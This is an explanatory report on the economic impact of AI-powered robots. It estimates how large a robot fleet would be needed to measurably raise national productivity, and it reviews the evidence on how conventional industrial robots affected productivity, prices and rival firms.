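# The economic impact of AI-powered robots: what it would take, and how earlier automation compares

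## AI-powered robots and what counts as a measurable economic impact

An AI-powered robot is a machine that uses a learned model, meaning software trained on data, to sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act on physical objects. Most factory robots instead follow a script that an engineer wrote for one task in one place. Scripted robots have worked in factories since the early 1960s, so economists have had decades to study their effects on output, wages and jobs. Learned control is much newer. It is appealing because it might let robots handle objects and places nobody programmed them for, and so do physical work that people still do. Investors have put record sums into AI-powered robots, but the robots' effect on national productivity and employment is still too small to see in official statistics.

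### Kinds of robot

The standard machine in factories is the industrial robot, a reprogrammable arm or similar manipulator that moves along several axes. A press photograph from the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's global association, shows a typical case, a line of arms made by ABB spot-welding car bodies. Such arms usually repeat a fixed sequence, often behind a fence.

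A mobile robot moves itself around. Carriers from Mobile Industrial Robots, for example, take pallets from a depot to a warehouse, where trucks with human drivers take over. Delivery robots and driverless vehicles are also mobile robots. A humanoid has a roughly human upper body on legs or wheels, and its makers intend it for workplaces built for people. Neura Robotics shows its humanoids working in car assembly. One example of an AI-powered robot is a KUKA arm that uses AI to grip parts and take them out of a box. A fixed script wouldn't work for this task because the parts rarely lie the same way twice.

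These categories overlap because "industrial", "mobile" and "humanoid" describe a robot's body and workplace, while "AI-powered" describes how it is controlled. The KUKA arm is both industrial and AI-powered. Neura also mounts an arm on a self-driving platform to stack products on pallets, so the combination is both industrial and mobile.

A humanoid robot does not necessarily use a learned model either. Most current uses of humanoids remain specialised and often need a person to control the machine remotely, according to a release from the federation that LiveNews.co.nz carried as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025* that ISO 8373, the international standard for robot vocabulary, requires a robot to have some degree of autonomy and classes a remotely controlled manipulator only as a "robotic device". Some of the humanoids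 in promotional videos may therefore not meet the standard's definition of a robot.

A robot can be AI-powered without being general-purpose, as with an arm that uses learned control only to pick parts from a box. In *Foreword*, the preface to the federation's yearbook on service robots, Kraus, Graf and Bregler (2025) contrasted the specialised machines that have dominated that market, each doing one task well at low cost, with the multipurpose, mostly humanoid machines that now attract massive investment. Sales of the multipurpose machines had so far been "very limited". A specialised AI-powered robot may pay for itself sooner than a multipurpose one.

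### The size of the existing fleet

The obvious baseline for any forecast about AI-powered robots is the number of conventional robots already in use. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59 percent, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with about 36,200.

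Five million robots is a modest number relative to the workforce. The International Federation of Robotics measures robot density as the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The world average has reached 152, or about one robot for every 66 workers. South Korea has the highest density at 1,066, more than one robot for every ten workers, and Germany has 469. Spending on new industrial robots is an even smaller share of the world economy. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, published in January 2026, valued a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion, which is roughly 0.015 percent of the more than $110 trillion the world produces each year.

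The federation forecasts steady growth in robot installations, to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is about 8 percent a year from the 2025 level, even though the federation also expects advances in AI, machine vision and sensing to expand what robots can do.

Service robots, which do useful tasks mostly outside production lines, are counted separately. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24 percent, and 117,500 of these were for transport and logistics. The same survey found about 7,000 full-size humanoids. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million robots, mainly for household chores, which are not counted in GDP when people do them unpaid.

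All of these totals depend on definitions, and some depend on assumptions. The International Federation of Robotics counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes. This definition excludes much automation that also replaces manual work, including dedicated loaders for machine tools, equipment built only to assemble circuit boards, and automated storage and retrieval systems in warehouses. The federation's count of service robots excludes military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and most drones. An arm on a mobile base appears in both counts, the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot.

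The figure of 5 million is also an estimate. Except in Japan, where the national association reports its own figure, the federation adds up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot stays in service for exactly 12 years. Müller, who directs the federation's statistics, notes that a pilot study in 2000 suggested a life closer to 15 years, while some of today's cheap robots probably last less than five. Factories installed somewhat more than 150,000 robots a year in the early 2010s, so assuming a 15-year life would add roughly half a million robots to the total.

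The service figures are less reliable. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. It also warns against comparing reports from different years. The figures cover one year's sales, whereas the 5 million is a stock.

The biggest gap in these statistics for the economics of AI is that none of them separates learned control from scripted control. The International Federation of Robotics sorts industrial robots by mechanical structure, industry and application, and service robots by application and type of movement. The federation has begun a dedicated survey of humanoids, starting with data for 2025, but a robot's shape is a poor guide to how it is controlled. Some of the 5 million industrial robots already use learned models for vision or gripping, but the published totals don't show how many.

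### Four measures of productivity and income

Suppose a packing firm buys robots, and we compare the year before with the year after. Value added is the firm's sales minus its spending on materials and services from other firms, here adjusted for inflation. Capital services are the use the firm gets from its machines and buildings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | $1,000,000 | $1,080,000 |
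| Hours worked | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Capital services (index) | 100 | 115 |
| Wages and benefits | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises from $50 to $54, or by 8 percent.

Labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, falls from 60 percent to about 56 percent because value added grows by 8 percent while pay stays the same. If pay also rose by 8 percent, the share would stay at 60 percent, so higher productivity does not by itself determine who gets the gain.

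Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its sources. The usual formula weights the growth of each input by its share of income:

output growth = (labour share × growth in hours) + (capital share × growth in capital services) + growth in total factor productivity

In the example, hours did not grow, so labour contributes nothing. Capital services grew by 15 percent and capital's starting share was 40 percent, so capital contributes 6 percentage points. The remaining 2 points of the 8 are growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. The firm got 8 percent more from each hour of work but only 2 percent more from its labour and capital combined, because most of the improvement came from additional equipment, which the firm had to pay for.

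Statisticians can't observe total factor productivity directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that measured inputs don't explain. This is a weakness when measuring the effect of robots, because the figure combines better technology with better management, a busier year and measurement error. The weights are also only right if each input earns roughly what it adds to output, which may not be true in markets with little competition.

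### Why a clear effect can vanish from national figures

Economists look for the effects of robots at three levels: in a single task or firm, across an industry or local labour market, and in the national accounts, the official record of a country's output and income.

The effects of robots are easiest to measure within a single task or firm. An engineer can time a robot and a worker at the same task, and a firm can compare its output per hour before and after it installed the machines. But firms that buy robots were often growing anyway, so a simple comparison with their rivals overstates the robots' effect.

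Studies of industries and local labour markets capture effects beyond the firms that adopt robots, including the sales that rivals lost and the workers who had to look for jobs elsewhere. But because these studies compare places or sectors that adopted many robots with others that adopted few, they miss gains that both groups share. For example, if robots make cars cheaper for everyone, people in towns without robots benefit too.

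The national accounts combine all of these effects with those of oil prices, recessions, pandemics and every other technology in use. A gain that is obvious in a warehouse can disappear in the accounts for several reasons, the simplest being that the affected work is a small share of the economy. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, 100,000 of whom pick orders in warehouses. Robots double the pickers' output per hour, which frees half of them for other work. If those 50,000 people move to jobs of average productivity, national output rises by 0.05 percent, which over ten years adds 0.005 percentage points to annual growth.

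The answer also depends on what the 50,000 displaced workers do next. If they find jobs half as productive as the average, the national gain shrinks to 0.025 percent. If they find no jobs, output stays the same while hours fall, and labour productivity rises by the full 0.05 percent. Measured productivity can therefore be higher when displaced workers stay unemployed than when they take poorly paid work, so employment needs to be assessed separately.

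Other reasons why the benefits of robots may not fully show up in economy-wide output are harder to quantify. A firm with robots may grow largely by taking customers from firms without them. In the first years, it also spends money and staff time on installation, training and redesign before the gains arrive. Some benefits, such as safer work or a cleaner house, are never counted in measured output.

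### A threshold of 0.1 percentage points

A reasonable working threshold for saying that robots have changed a national economy is 0.1 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, sustained for a decade. If output per hour would otherwise grow by 1.5 percent a year, it would grow by 1.6 percent instead. After ten years it would be about 1 percent higher than without the robots. In an economy the size of America's, about $30 trillion, that is roughly $300 billion of extra output a year.

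The 0.1-point threshold is a convention, but it should not be much lower, because official agencies usually publish growth rates to one decimal place and a smaller change would not show in the headline figures. Growth also varies far more than this from year to year. In the United States, output per hour in the nonfarm business sector fell by more than 1 percent in 2022 and rose by more than 2 percent in 2024. In 2020 it jumped, largely because shutdowns removed many low-wage service jobs from the average. Because a single good year proves little, the threshold requires ten.

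Revisions also make measurement harder. In September 2024, nearly two years after 2022 ended, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of that year's GDP growth from 1.9 to 2.5 percent, a change six times the size of the threshold.

Even ten-year averages of productivity growth are noisy. If yearly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the years are independent, the ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.5 points (1.5 divided by the square root of ten). An effect of 0.1 points would be too small to detect in the national series.

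Economists would have to estimate the national effect by measuring gains in the firms and industries that use the robots and weighting each by its size. The threshold matters here because smaller effects are harder to detect. Suppose the robots work in industries that produce a fifth of national output. A national effect of 0.1 points a year then requires those industries to gain 0.5 points a year, or about 5 percent over the decade, and researchers could hope to find a gap of that size by comparing them with other industries. A national effect of 0.02 points would require those industries to gain only 0.1 points a year, and ordinary data revisions could create or erase a gap that small. It would be very hard to attribute such an effect to robots, even though it might be worth tens of billions of dollars and might eliminate a great many jobs in particular towns.

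For AI-powered robots to pass the threshold, and for anyone to know that they had, six conditions would have to hold:

- Capability: the robots do useful tasks reliably, including with objects and in places that their training did not cover.
- Cost: an hour of robot work, with installation, supervision and repairs in the price, is cheaper than the human work it replaces.
- Numbers: enough robots are doing paid work, as distinct from sitting in order books, laboratories and pilot projects.
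- Reorganisation of work: firms redesign buildings, processes and jobs around the machines.
- Absorption of displaced labour: people whose tasks the robots take over find other productive work.
- Visibility in statistics: the gains take a form that official figures record, and are large enough to tell apart from everything else that moves them.

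## From cheaper tasks to national productivity: how many robots would it take?

About 10 million robots, each doing the work of two people at 30 percent lower cost, would add roughly 0.1 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth for a decade. Ten million is twice the number of industrial robots now in use worldwide. The estimate comes from a short formula that economists use to convert savings on individual tasks into gains in national productivity. The result depends mostly on how much cheaper the robots are than the people they replace.

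### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved the underlying result in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as:

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

Here TFP is national total factor productivity, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. If firms with sales worth 4 percent of GDP learn to get 10 percent more from the same inputs, national productivity rises by about 0.4 percent. For automation, the more convenient version deals with tasks:

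growth in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × proportional cost saving

Suppose American firms spend $1 trillion a year on certain physical tasks, in an economy that produces $30 trillion, and robots then do the same tasks for $700 billion. This frees labour and equipment worth $300 billion a year for other uses. In a competitive economy, a dollar spent on labour or equipment yields about a dollar of output wherever it is spent, so the freed resources produce about $300 billion of other things. Total output rises by about 1 percent, which is the tasks' share of GDP (3.3 percent) times the cost saving (30 percent).

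Other firms will also adjust. Some will buy more of the cheaper service, and others will hire the people who used to provide it. The formula leaves out these adjustments because, in an economy that already uses its resources well, moving a few of them to other uses changes total output very little. Because of this result, known as the envelope theorem, economists can use the formula without a model of the whole economy, but they can trust the answer only for fairly small changes.

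### Acemoglu's estimate for AI, and the replies

The best-known use of the formula for AI is by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. His estimate concerns AI in general, and his evidence comes largely from office work, so it is not a forecast for robots. But anyone making such a forecast would need the same four inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set them out one by one:

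- Tasks that AI could speed up considerably account for 19.9 percent of GDP.
- Using AI will pay in 23 percent of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision at US firms.
- AI saves 27 percent of labour costs where firms use it, the average result of one experiment with professional writing and one study of customer service.
- Labour makes up 57 percent of the cost of the affected tasks.

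Multiplying these gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In the published version of the paper, the upper limit is 0.66 percent. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 percent because the early evidence comes from easy-to-learn tasks with clear measures of success. Physical tasks also vary in how easily success can be measured. A warehouse can easily check whether a parcel reached the right bin, but a hospital would find it much harder to measure how gently a robot turned a patient in bed.

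Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and change three inputs. They put the exposed share at 60 percent, based on a study of workers' abilities instead of their tasks. They expect AI to be profitable in 50 percent of exposed tasks, because computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year. They also raise the labour saving to 40 percent by adding a study of programmers. The result is a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the draft, also called a gain of about 0.7 points a year plausible.

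The labour savings in these estimates come from two kinds of measurement. The experiments with writers and programmers measured how much less time a task took, and 40 percent less time means a 40 percent lower labour cost. The customer service study measured how much more each worker produced. A worker who produces 25 percent more costs only 20 percent less per unit, because 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. Treating the increase in output as an equal cut in cost therefore overstates the saving, but correcting this lowers Aghion and Bunel's central estimate only from 0.68 to about 0.66 percentage points a year.

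Treating a productivity gain as an equal percentage cut in costs creates a larger error as the gain grows. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers working with language models, projects a productivity gain of 175 percent. It multiplies this by the 19.9 percent of tasks exposed to AI and a labour share of 57 percent to get a gain of 20 percent over ten years. But no cost can fall by 175 percent. If output per worker rises by 175 percent, labour cost per unit falls by 64 percent, which reduces the estimate to about 7 percent. The calculation also assumes that using AI is profitable in every exposed task. If it were profitable in only 23 percent of them, as in Acemoglu's version, the gain would be under 2 percent.

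I take two lessons for robots from this dispute.

Economists who use the same formula can still differ tenfold on its inputs, so an estimate should state each input. The saving must be measured as the fall in the full cost of the task, because a robot's speed alone does not determine whether it saves money.

### The size of the fleet

Adding 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity for ten years would raise annual output by about $300 billion by the end of the decade. If robots cut the cost of the tasks they took over by 30 percent, they would have to take over tasks that cost $1 trillion a year to produce that gain.

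If a worker doing such tasks costs $52,000 a year ($25 an hour for 2,080 hours), the tasks occupy about 19 million people, or roughly one American worker in eight. A robot that works at human speed for two shifts replaces two workers, so doing all these tasks would take 9.6 million robots.

The same calculation can start from a single robot. It does work that used to cost $104,000 a year and saves 30 percent of that, or $31,200. Dividing $300 billion by $31,200 again gives 9.6 million robots.

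Actual GDP is somewhat above $30 trillion. Its dollar value rose at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Each additional trillion dollars of GDP adds about 0.3 million robots to the total, so 10 million is a fair round number.

Building such a fleet in ten years would mean adding almost a million robots a year, not counting replacements for those that wear out. That is more than all the world's factories now install each year.

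The table changes one assumption at a time. The throughput ratio is a robot's output per hour divided by a human worker's on the same task.

| Cost saving | Throughput ratio | Shifts | Workers whose tasks robots take over (millions) | Robots needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 2 | 19 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 2 | 58 | 29 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 2 | 19 | 19 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2 | 19 | 6.4 |
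| 30% | 1.0 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3 | 19 | 6.4 |

Halving any of the three assumptions doubles the number of robots needed, but in practice the saving matters most. It can be anything from zero upwards, whereas the hours in a year limit a robot to about four shifts. The saving is also the only assumption that changes how many workers the robots displace. At a saving of 10 percent, robots would have to take over the work of 58 million people, more than a third of everyone employed in the United States.

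The table also overstates the savings from slow robots, because it holds the saving at 30 percent whatever their speed. A robot that saves 30 percent on $104,000 of work costs $72,800 a year, including supervision and repairs. If it works at 80 percent of human speed and still costs $72,800, it replaces only $83,200 of work. The saving drops to $10,400 per robot, and the fleet needed triples to 29 million. At 70 percent of human speed there is no saving, so no number of robots would reach the target.

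An increase in speed has an equally large effect. At 120 percent of human speed and the same annual cost, 5.8 million robots would be enough. Longer hours also lower the cost of each completed task, although a third shift adds wear and supervision. Small differences in reliability and speed have a large effect on national productivity because they change that cost.

### Why labour productivity can rise more than total factor productivity

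The threshold in the previous section was 0.1 points of labour productivity growth, and Hulten's theorem deals with total factor productivity. The two differ because robots are capital. Rearranging the growth accounting formula gives:

growth in labour productivity = growth in total factor productivity + (capital share × growth in capital per hour worked)

In the example, robots that cost $700 billion a year take over work worth $1 trillion, and the 19 million displaced workers go on to produce $1 trillion of other things. The effect on GDP then depends on where the robots come from.

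If firms pay for the robots by cutting other investment, the country loses the $700 billion that the other equipment would have produced, and GDP rises by $300 billion, or 1 percent. If the robots instead add to the total capital stock, because households save more or foreigners lend, GDP rises by the full $1 trillion, or 3.3 percent. Of this, 2.3 percentage points come from additional capital and 1 point from total factor productivity. Hours worked don't change in either case, so labour productivity rises by the same percentage as GDP.

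If the robots were entirely additional, 2.9 million of them would raise labour productivity by 1 percent over the decade. This is a lower limit, because part of a robot's annual cost is the pay of technicians and supervisors, whose hours count as labour. At a 30 percent saving, the fleet needed to cross the threshold is therefore between 3 million and 10 million robots. Even 3 million is about 75 times the number of industrial robots that American factories installed in 2025.

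The larger rise in labour productivity overstates how much better off people are, because somebody has to give up consumption to pay for the robots or repay the lenders later. GDP also includes the production of robots that replace worn-out ones, which doesn't add to consumption. The $300 billion saving is therefore a better guide to the gain in living standards than the $1 trillion of extra output.

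### So-so automation

Machines can replace many workers and still add little to output. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, where the technology is just good enough for firms to adopt but barely cheaper than the people it replaces.

If robots took over work that 10 million people had done at a cost of $520 billion a year, those people would have to find other work no matter how much the robots saved. If the robots were 60 percent cheaper, the country would gain $312 billion a year. If they were 5 percent cheaper, it would gain $26 billion, which is less than 0.1 percent of GDP and would add under 0.01 percentage points to annual growth.

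Acemoglu and Restrepo separate two effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production increases output and incomes, so that people spend more on everything else. The displacement effect depends on how many tasks the robots take over, and the productivity effect depends on how much money they save. A robot that barely saves money can therefore be worse for workers as a group than one that saves a lot.

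Firms still have good reason to buy mediocre robots. A 5 percent cut in costs is valuable to a company with thin margins, even if it hardly matters to the country. Taxes can also make a robot cheaper for a firm when it saves society nothing. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages but not on a robot's work, so a 5 percent saving could consist entirely of avoided tax. The government would then lose at least as much revenue as the firm saved.

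### Where the formula could go wrong

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with the electricity industry, each of which has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. The theorem implies that losing the same fraction of either would do equal damage, but a large power failure would be far worse because so much other production stops without electricity. They calculate that such effects raised the impact of the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. By contrast, the theorem usually overstates the gains from improvements, because abundant cheap electricity is of limited use without more of everything else.

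For a robot fleet of the size considered here, the approximation does little harm. The result depends on how much more of the work people buy once its cost has fallen by 30 percent:

- If they buy the same amount as before, output rises by 1.0 percent.
- If they keep spending the same share of their income on it, and so buy about 43 percent more, output rises by 1.2 percent.
- If they buy about twice as much, output rises by 1.4 percent.

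The simple sum is thus slightly too low for a single round of savings, but too high if it is applied repeatedly with the original share of GDP. If people buy no more of the work than before, the first 30 percent saving cuts its cost from $1 trillion to $700 billion, so a second saves only $210 billion. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the shift of spending towards industries with slow productivity growth reduced the cumulative growth of US total factor productivity between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. Researchers dispute whether fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, as the survey of recent models in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) shows.

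More seriously, the formula covers only savings on tasks that people already do, so it misses products that nobody could make before and work that was never worth paying a person for. It also misses faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this its main objection, arguing that a larger role for computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate, and note that laboratories still have to test the millions of new materials that AI proposes. Robots might do some of that testing. All of this would make the true gain larger than the formula implies, but nobody can reliably say by how much.

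Weak competition would have the opposite effect. Hulten's theorem applies to an efficient economy, in which prices reflect costs. If a few companies controlled the best robots or the models that run them, they could charge almost as much as the workers cost, and fewer firms would switch. Coeuré (2024), responding to Acemoglu's paper, pointed out that even its modest projected gains require AI to spread across the broader economy, and that competition authorities were already looking into possible choke points.

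Full employment is the premise most likely to fail in a way that hurts people. The model behind the theorem assumes a fixed supply of labour and a job for every worker, so anyone a robot displaces immediately produces something of equal value elsewhere. In the earlier example, robots take over $1 trillion of tasks, and firms pay for the robots by cutting other investment. If 30 percent of the 19 million displaced workers never work again, the country loses $300 billion of output, which cancels the entire gain. The same happens if they all find new jobs but produce 30 percent less.

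The share of displaced workers who can stay jobless before total output falls always equals the cost saving. That share is 60 percent if robots are 60 percent cheaper than people, but only 5 percent if they are 5 percent cheaper.

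## What conventional industrial robots did for productivity

General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. The Unimate could only replay a stored sequence of movements, but that was enough for this job because every casting had the same shape and came out at the same spot. The work was also hot, heavy and unpleasant for people. In 1969 the company used Unimates to spot-weld car bodies at Lordstown, Ohio, and welding became one of the main uses of robots.

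Scripted robots need this kind of regularity because a technician can program one cheaply only if the position, reach, weight and grasp stay nearly the same each time, as the reference article *Industrial Robot* explains. Given that regularity, many robots repeat a motion to within a few thousandths of an inch, 24 hours a day.

Robots spread first in Japan, from the early 1970s, and then in Germany. Most other rich countries followed about a decade later, according to *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, by Cette, Spiezia and Nobile. In the early 1980s the press was promoting robots as a way to raise American productivity, and congressional staff were asking the Office of Technology Assessment about them. Robots spread unevenly across industries. In 2021 makers of cars and other transport equipment had about 45 percent of the world's industrial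 robots, and makers of electronics and electrical equipment had another 30 percent.

Falling prices helped, with the average price of a robot in six large rich economies dropping by about half between 1990 and 2005. Robots also became faster and more precise, so the price of a given level of performance fell by about 80 percent. This quality-adjusted figure is uncertain. Cette and colleagues report that one method gave a yearly fall of 11 percent with American data and 29 percent with Japanese data. Over 15 years, those rates compound to falls of 83 percent and more than 99 percent.

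### An estimate of 0.36 percentage points a year

The best-known estimate of these robots' effect on productivity comes from *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018). It compared 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007, and concluded that the growing use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. That increase is more than three times the threshold of 0.1 points, and about a sixth of all labour productivity growth in those countries. Without the additional robots, output per hour in 2007 would have been 5.1 percent lower. Yet robots made up just over 2 percent of the capital stock, according to Graetz and Michaels' summary of their work.

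They built the estimate from the International Federation of Robotics' delivery figures. For each industry in each country, they added up the deliveries, assumed a tenth of the robots wore out each year, and divided the resulting stock by hours worked. Average robot density rose from 0.58 to 1.48 robots per million hours worked. They then tested whether output per hour had grown faster where density had risen more.

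Robot density rose sharply in a few industries and barely changed in the rest. Graetz and Michaels therefore ranked the increases from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) and used the ranks instead of the raw increases, so that extreme cases wouldn't dominate the result.

A link between robots and productivity growth doesn't show that robots caused the growth. A car industry with booming sales can afford new equipment, and its output per hour might have risen anyway. Graetz and Michaels dealt with this problem by using instruments, which are variables that predict how many robots an industry will adopt but have no other connection with its later productivity. Economists use an instrument to predict each industry's robot adoption, then test whether productivity grew faster where predicted adoption was higher. This leaves out any adoption that came from a boom in sales, provided the instrument is unrelated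 to the boom.

"Robots at Work" uses "replaceable hours" as one of its instruments for robot adoption. It classifies a US occupation from 1980, before robots were common, as replaceable if robots could do at least part of its work by 2012, as they could with welding. The instrument is the share of an industry's 1980 working hours that came from these occupations. It predicted robot adoption well and had no significant relationship with productivity growth in the years before robots arrived.

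*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels) used replaceable hours as its only instrument in the 2015 working paper. The published version added a second instrument, "reaching and handling", which measures how much of an industry's physical work in 1980 consisted of reaching for and handling objects, compared with other physical demands. Robot arms are relatively good at both tasks.

Both instruments come from American data, so each has the same value for an industry in every country. This means they can't separate the effect of robots from that of anything else that changed in the same industries after 1993. For instance, if factories with many welders also bought more computer-controlled machine tools, the estimated benefits of robots would include those of the machine tools.

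Graetz and Michaels also found that robots raised total factor productivity and lowered the prices of what the industries sold. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner reran the analysis with almost the same data in *Robots at Work?* (2021). Using the replaceable-hours instrument, they found that the effect on total factor productivity was about three-quarters as large as the effect on labour productivity, so most of the gain in labour productivity did not come from having more equipment. Prices fell about 70 percent as much as labour productivity rose, which would mean that customers received most of the benefit.

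### Leaving out industries with almost no robots

Bekhtiar and colleagues' main objection is that the comparison includes industries with almost no robots. The original 14 industries include construction, agriculture, utilities, and education and research, where robot density rose by an average of 0.03 robots per million hours, compared with 1.8 in manufacturing and mining. Ranking the increases hides this difference, because one negligible increase can still rank well above another. Factories also differ from schools and building sites in many other ways that affect productivity, such as their exposure to foreign competition, and the effects of those differences can be mistaken for effects of robots.

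When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only manufacturing and mining, the effect of robots on labour productivity fell by about half in the instrumented estimates. The effect on total factor productivity shrank less and remained statistically significant. The effect on prices also fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found that "reaching and handling" fails as an instrument in this sample. An instrument has to push adoption in the same direction everywhere, but among the industries that really used robots, those with more reaching and handling adopted fewer.

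Graetz and Michaels calculated their figure of 0.36 percentage points a year from an ordinary regression, without either instrument. The regression allowed for separate trends in each country and industry, which gave a more cautious result. For manufacturing and mining alone, the same procedure gives about 0.25 points a year. The instrumented estimate for all 14 industries, with a full set of controls, would imply that robots raised output per hour in 2007 by 13.5 percent, which Bekhtiar and colleagues consider unreasonably high.

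### Why growth accounting finds so much less

Growth accounting estimates how much robots add to labor productivity growth by multiplying the growth of robot capital per hour worked by robots' share of national income. That share is the yearly cost of owning the robots divided by GDP. The cost includes interest, wear, and the loss in value as newer robots become cheaper.

Suppose a country's robots are worth 0.3 percent of GDP, roughly the figure for Germany. If owning them costs 20 percent of their value each year, their share of income is 0.06 percent. If robot capital per hour worked grows by 15 percent a year, robots contribute 0.06 percent of 15, or 0.009 percentage points a year, to productivity growth. This is one-fortieth of Graetz and Michaels's estimate.

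Growth accounting doesn't always give such small numbers. Cette, Devillard and Spiezia used it in *The contribution of robots to productivity growth in 30 OECD countries* to separate robots' contribution from that of other capital. In later work (2023), they found significant contributions in Germany and Japan between 1975 and 1995, in France and Italy between 1995 and 2005, and in several Eastern European countries after that. But they took the effect of each robot from Graetz and Michaels, so their results are not independent evidence for or against the original estimate.

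The paper with Nobile calculates the contribution both by valuing robots at their cost, as in the example above, and by using Graetz and Michaels's estimates. The table shows the results in percentage points of annual growth. "Additional capital" is the effect of more robot capital per hour worked.

| Country and period | Robots valued at cost: additional capital | Graetz and Michaels's effects: additional capital | Graetz and Michaels's effects: with total factor productivity |
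|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1995–2005 | 0.009 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Germany, 2005–2022 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| United States, 1995–2005 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| United States, 2005–2022 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Japan, 1975–1995 | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The data behind the Japanese figure at cost are probably flawed, because Japan had more robots per hour worked than any other country in the sample, yet its figure is a tenth of the American one for the same years (0.001). The German figure is more credible, since it matches the rough calculation above.

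Cette and colleagues suggest that the federation's figures undervalue each robot, that the price index misses some of the improvement in quality, and that Graetz and Michaels may have overestimated the effect. They think the undervaluation explains most of the gap.

The cost-based figure leaves out part of robots' effect on productivity. It counts only the price of the arm, but a working robot also needs grippers, conveyors, safety equipment and engineering, which statisticians record elsewhere. Firms also buy robots because they expect to save more than they spend. The excess belongs in total factor productivity, but the cost-based figure excludes it because the necessary industry data don't exist.

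If Graetz and Michaels's figure is right, each additional robot raised output by as much as about 28 workers would produce. A million hours is the yearly work of about 500 people. Over the 14 years, density rose by 0.9 robots per million hours, which by their estimate raised output per hour by 5.1 percent, equivalent to the output of about 25 workers. A robot that ran around the clock at twice human speed would do the work of only about eight. The rest would have to come from things that arrived with the robots, such as redesigned production lines, better software and fewer defects. Some of these are complementary investments that would not have happened without robots, but other changes, such as better management, might have happened anyway.

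Even a generous version of the cost-based calculation gives only about 0.05 points a year for Germany, which is half the threshold, although Germany is one of the most heavily robotised economies in the world. This version assumes that complete robot systems were worth three times as much as the arms, and that they halved the cost of the tasks they took over. The first assumption triples the contribution from additional capital to almost 0.03 points a year. Under the second, the cost saving equals the systems' own yearly cost, 0.18 percent of GDP, which adds about 0.02 points a year if it builds up over a decade. The true figure could be higher if robots made possible products that people could not have made by hand, but it would have to be more than seven times higher to reach 0.36.

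### Gains at adopting firms and losses at their rivals

The best firm-level evidence on robots comes from a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers, which Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) used to follow firms from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years, compared with similar firms that did not. They also employed about 10 percent more people, so output per worker rose by roughly 9 to 14 percent.

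The Spanish adopters already had higher output and labour productivity than non-adopters before they bought robots. Koch and colleagues therefore compared changes over time instead of levels, and gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand. This removes differences that the survey records, but not the effect of unrecorded events, such as hiring a good production manager or winning a large contract, that could lead a firm both to buy robots and to expand.

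In a separate estimate of total factor productivity, meant to account for this kind of selection, only exporters gained, and their gains were small. Exporters sell to a larger market, so they can spread the cost of a robot over more units. ITIF's *Robot Imports Improved Productivity of French Manufacturing Firms* (2023) reports a similar pattern of selection in France, where adopters were larger and had a higher share of highly skilled staff. It also reports faster growth in value added per worker at firms with greater exposure to robots. *Robots in action* (Shahin, Ballestar de las Heras and Sanz, 2024) also found higher output and exports at firms that adopted robots.

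Spanish firms without robots lost sales and were more likely to close as robots spread through their industry, so the firms that adopted robots grew partly by taking business from them. An industry's average productivity can still rise, because production moves to firms that were already more efficient, but the national gain is much smaller than one would infer from the adopters' growth.

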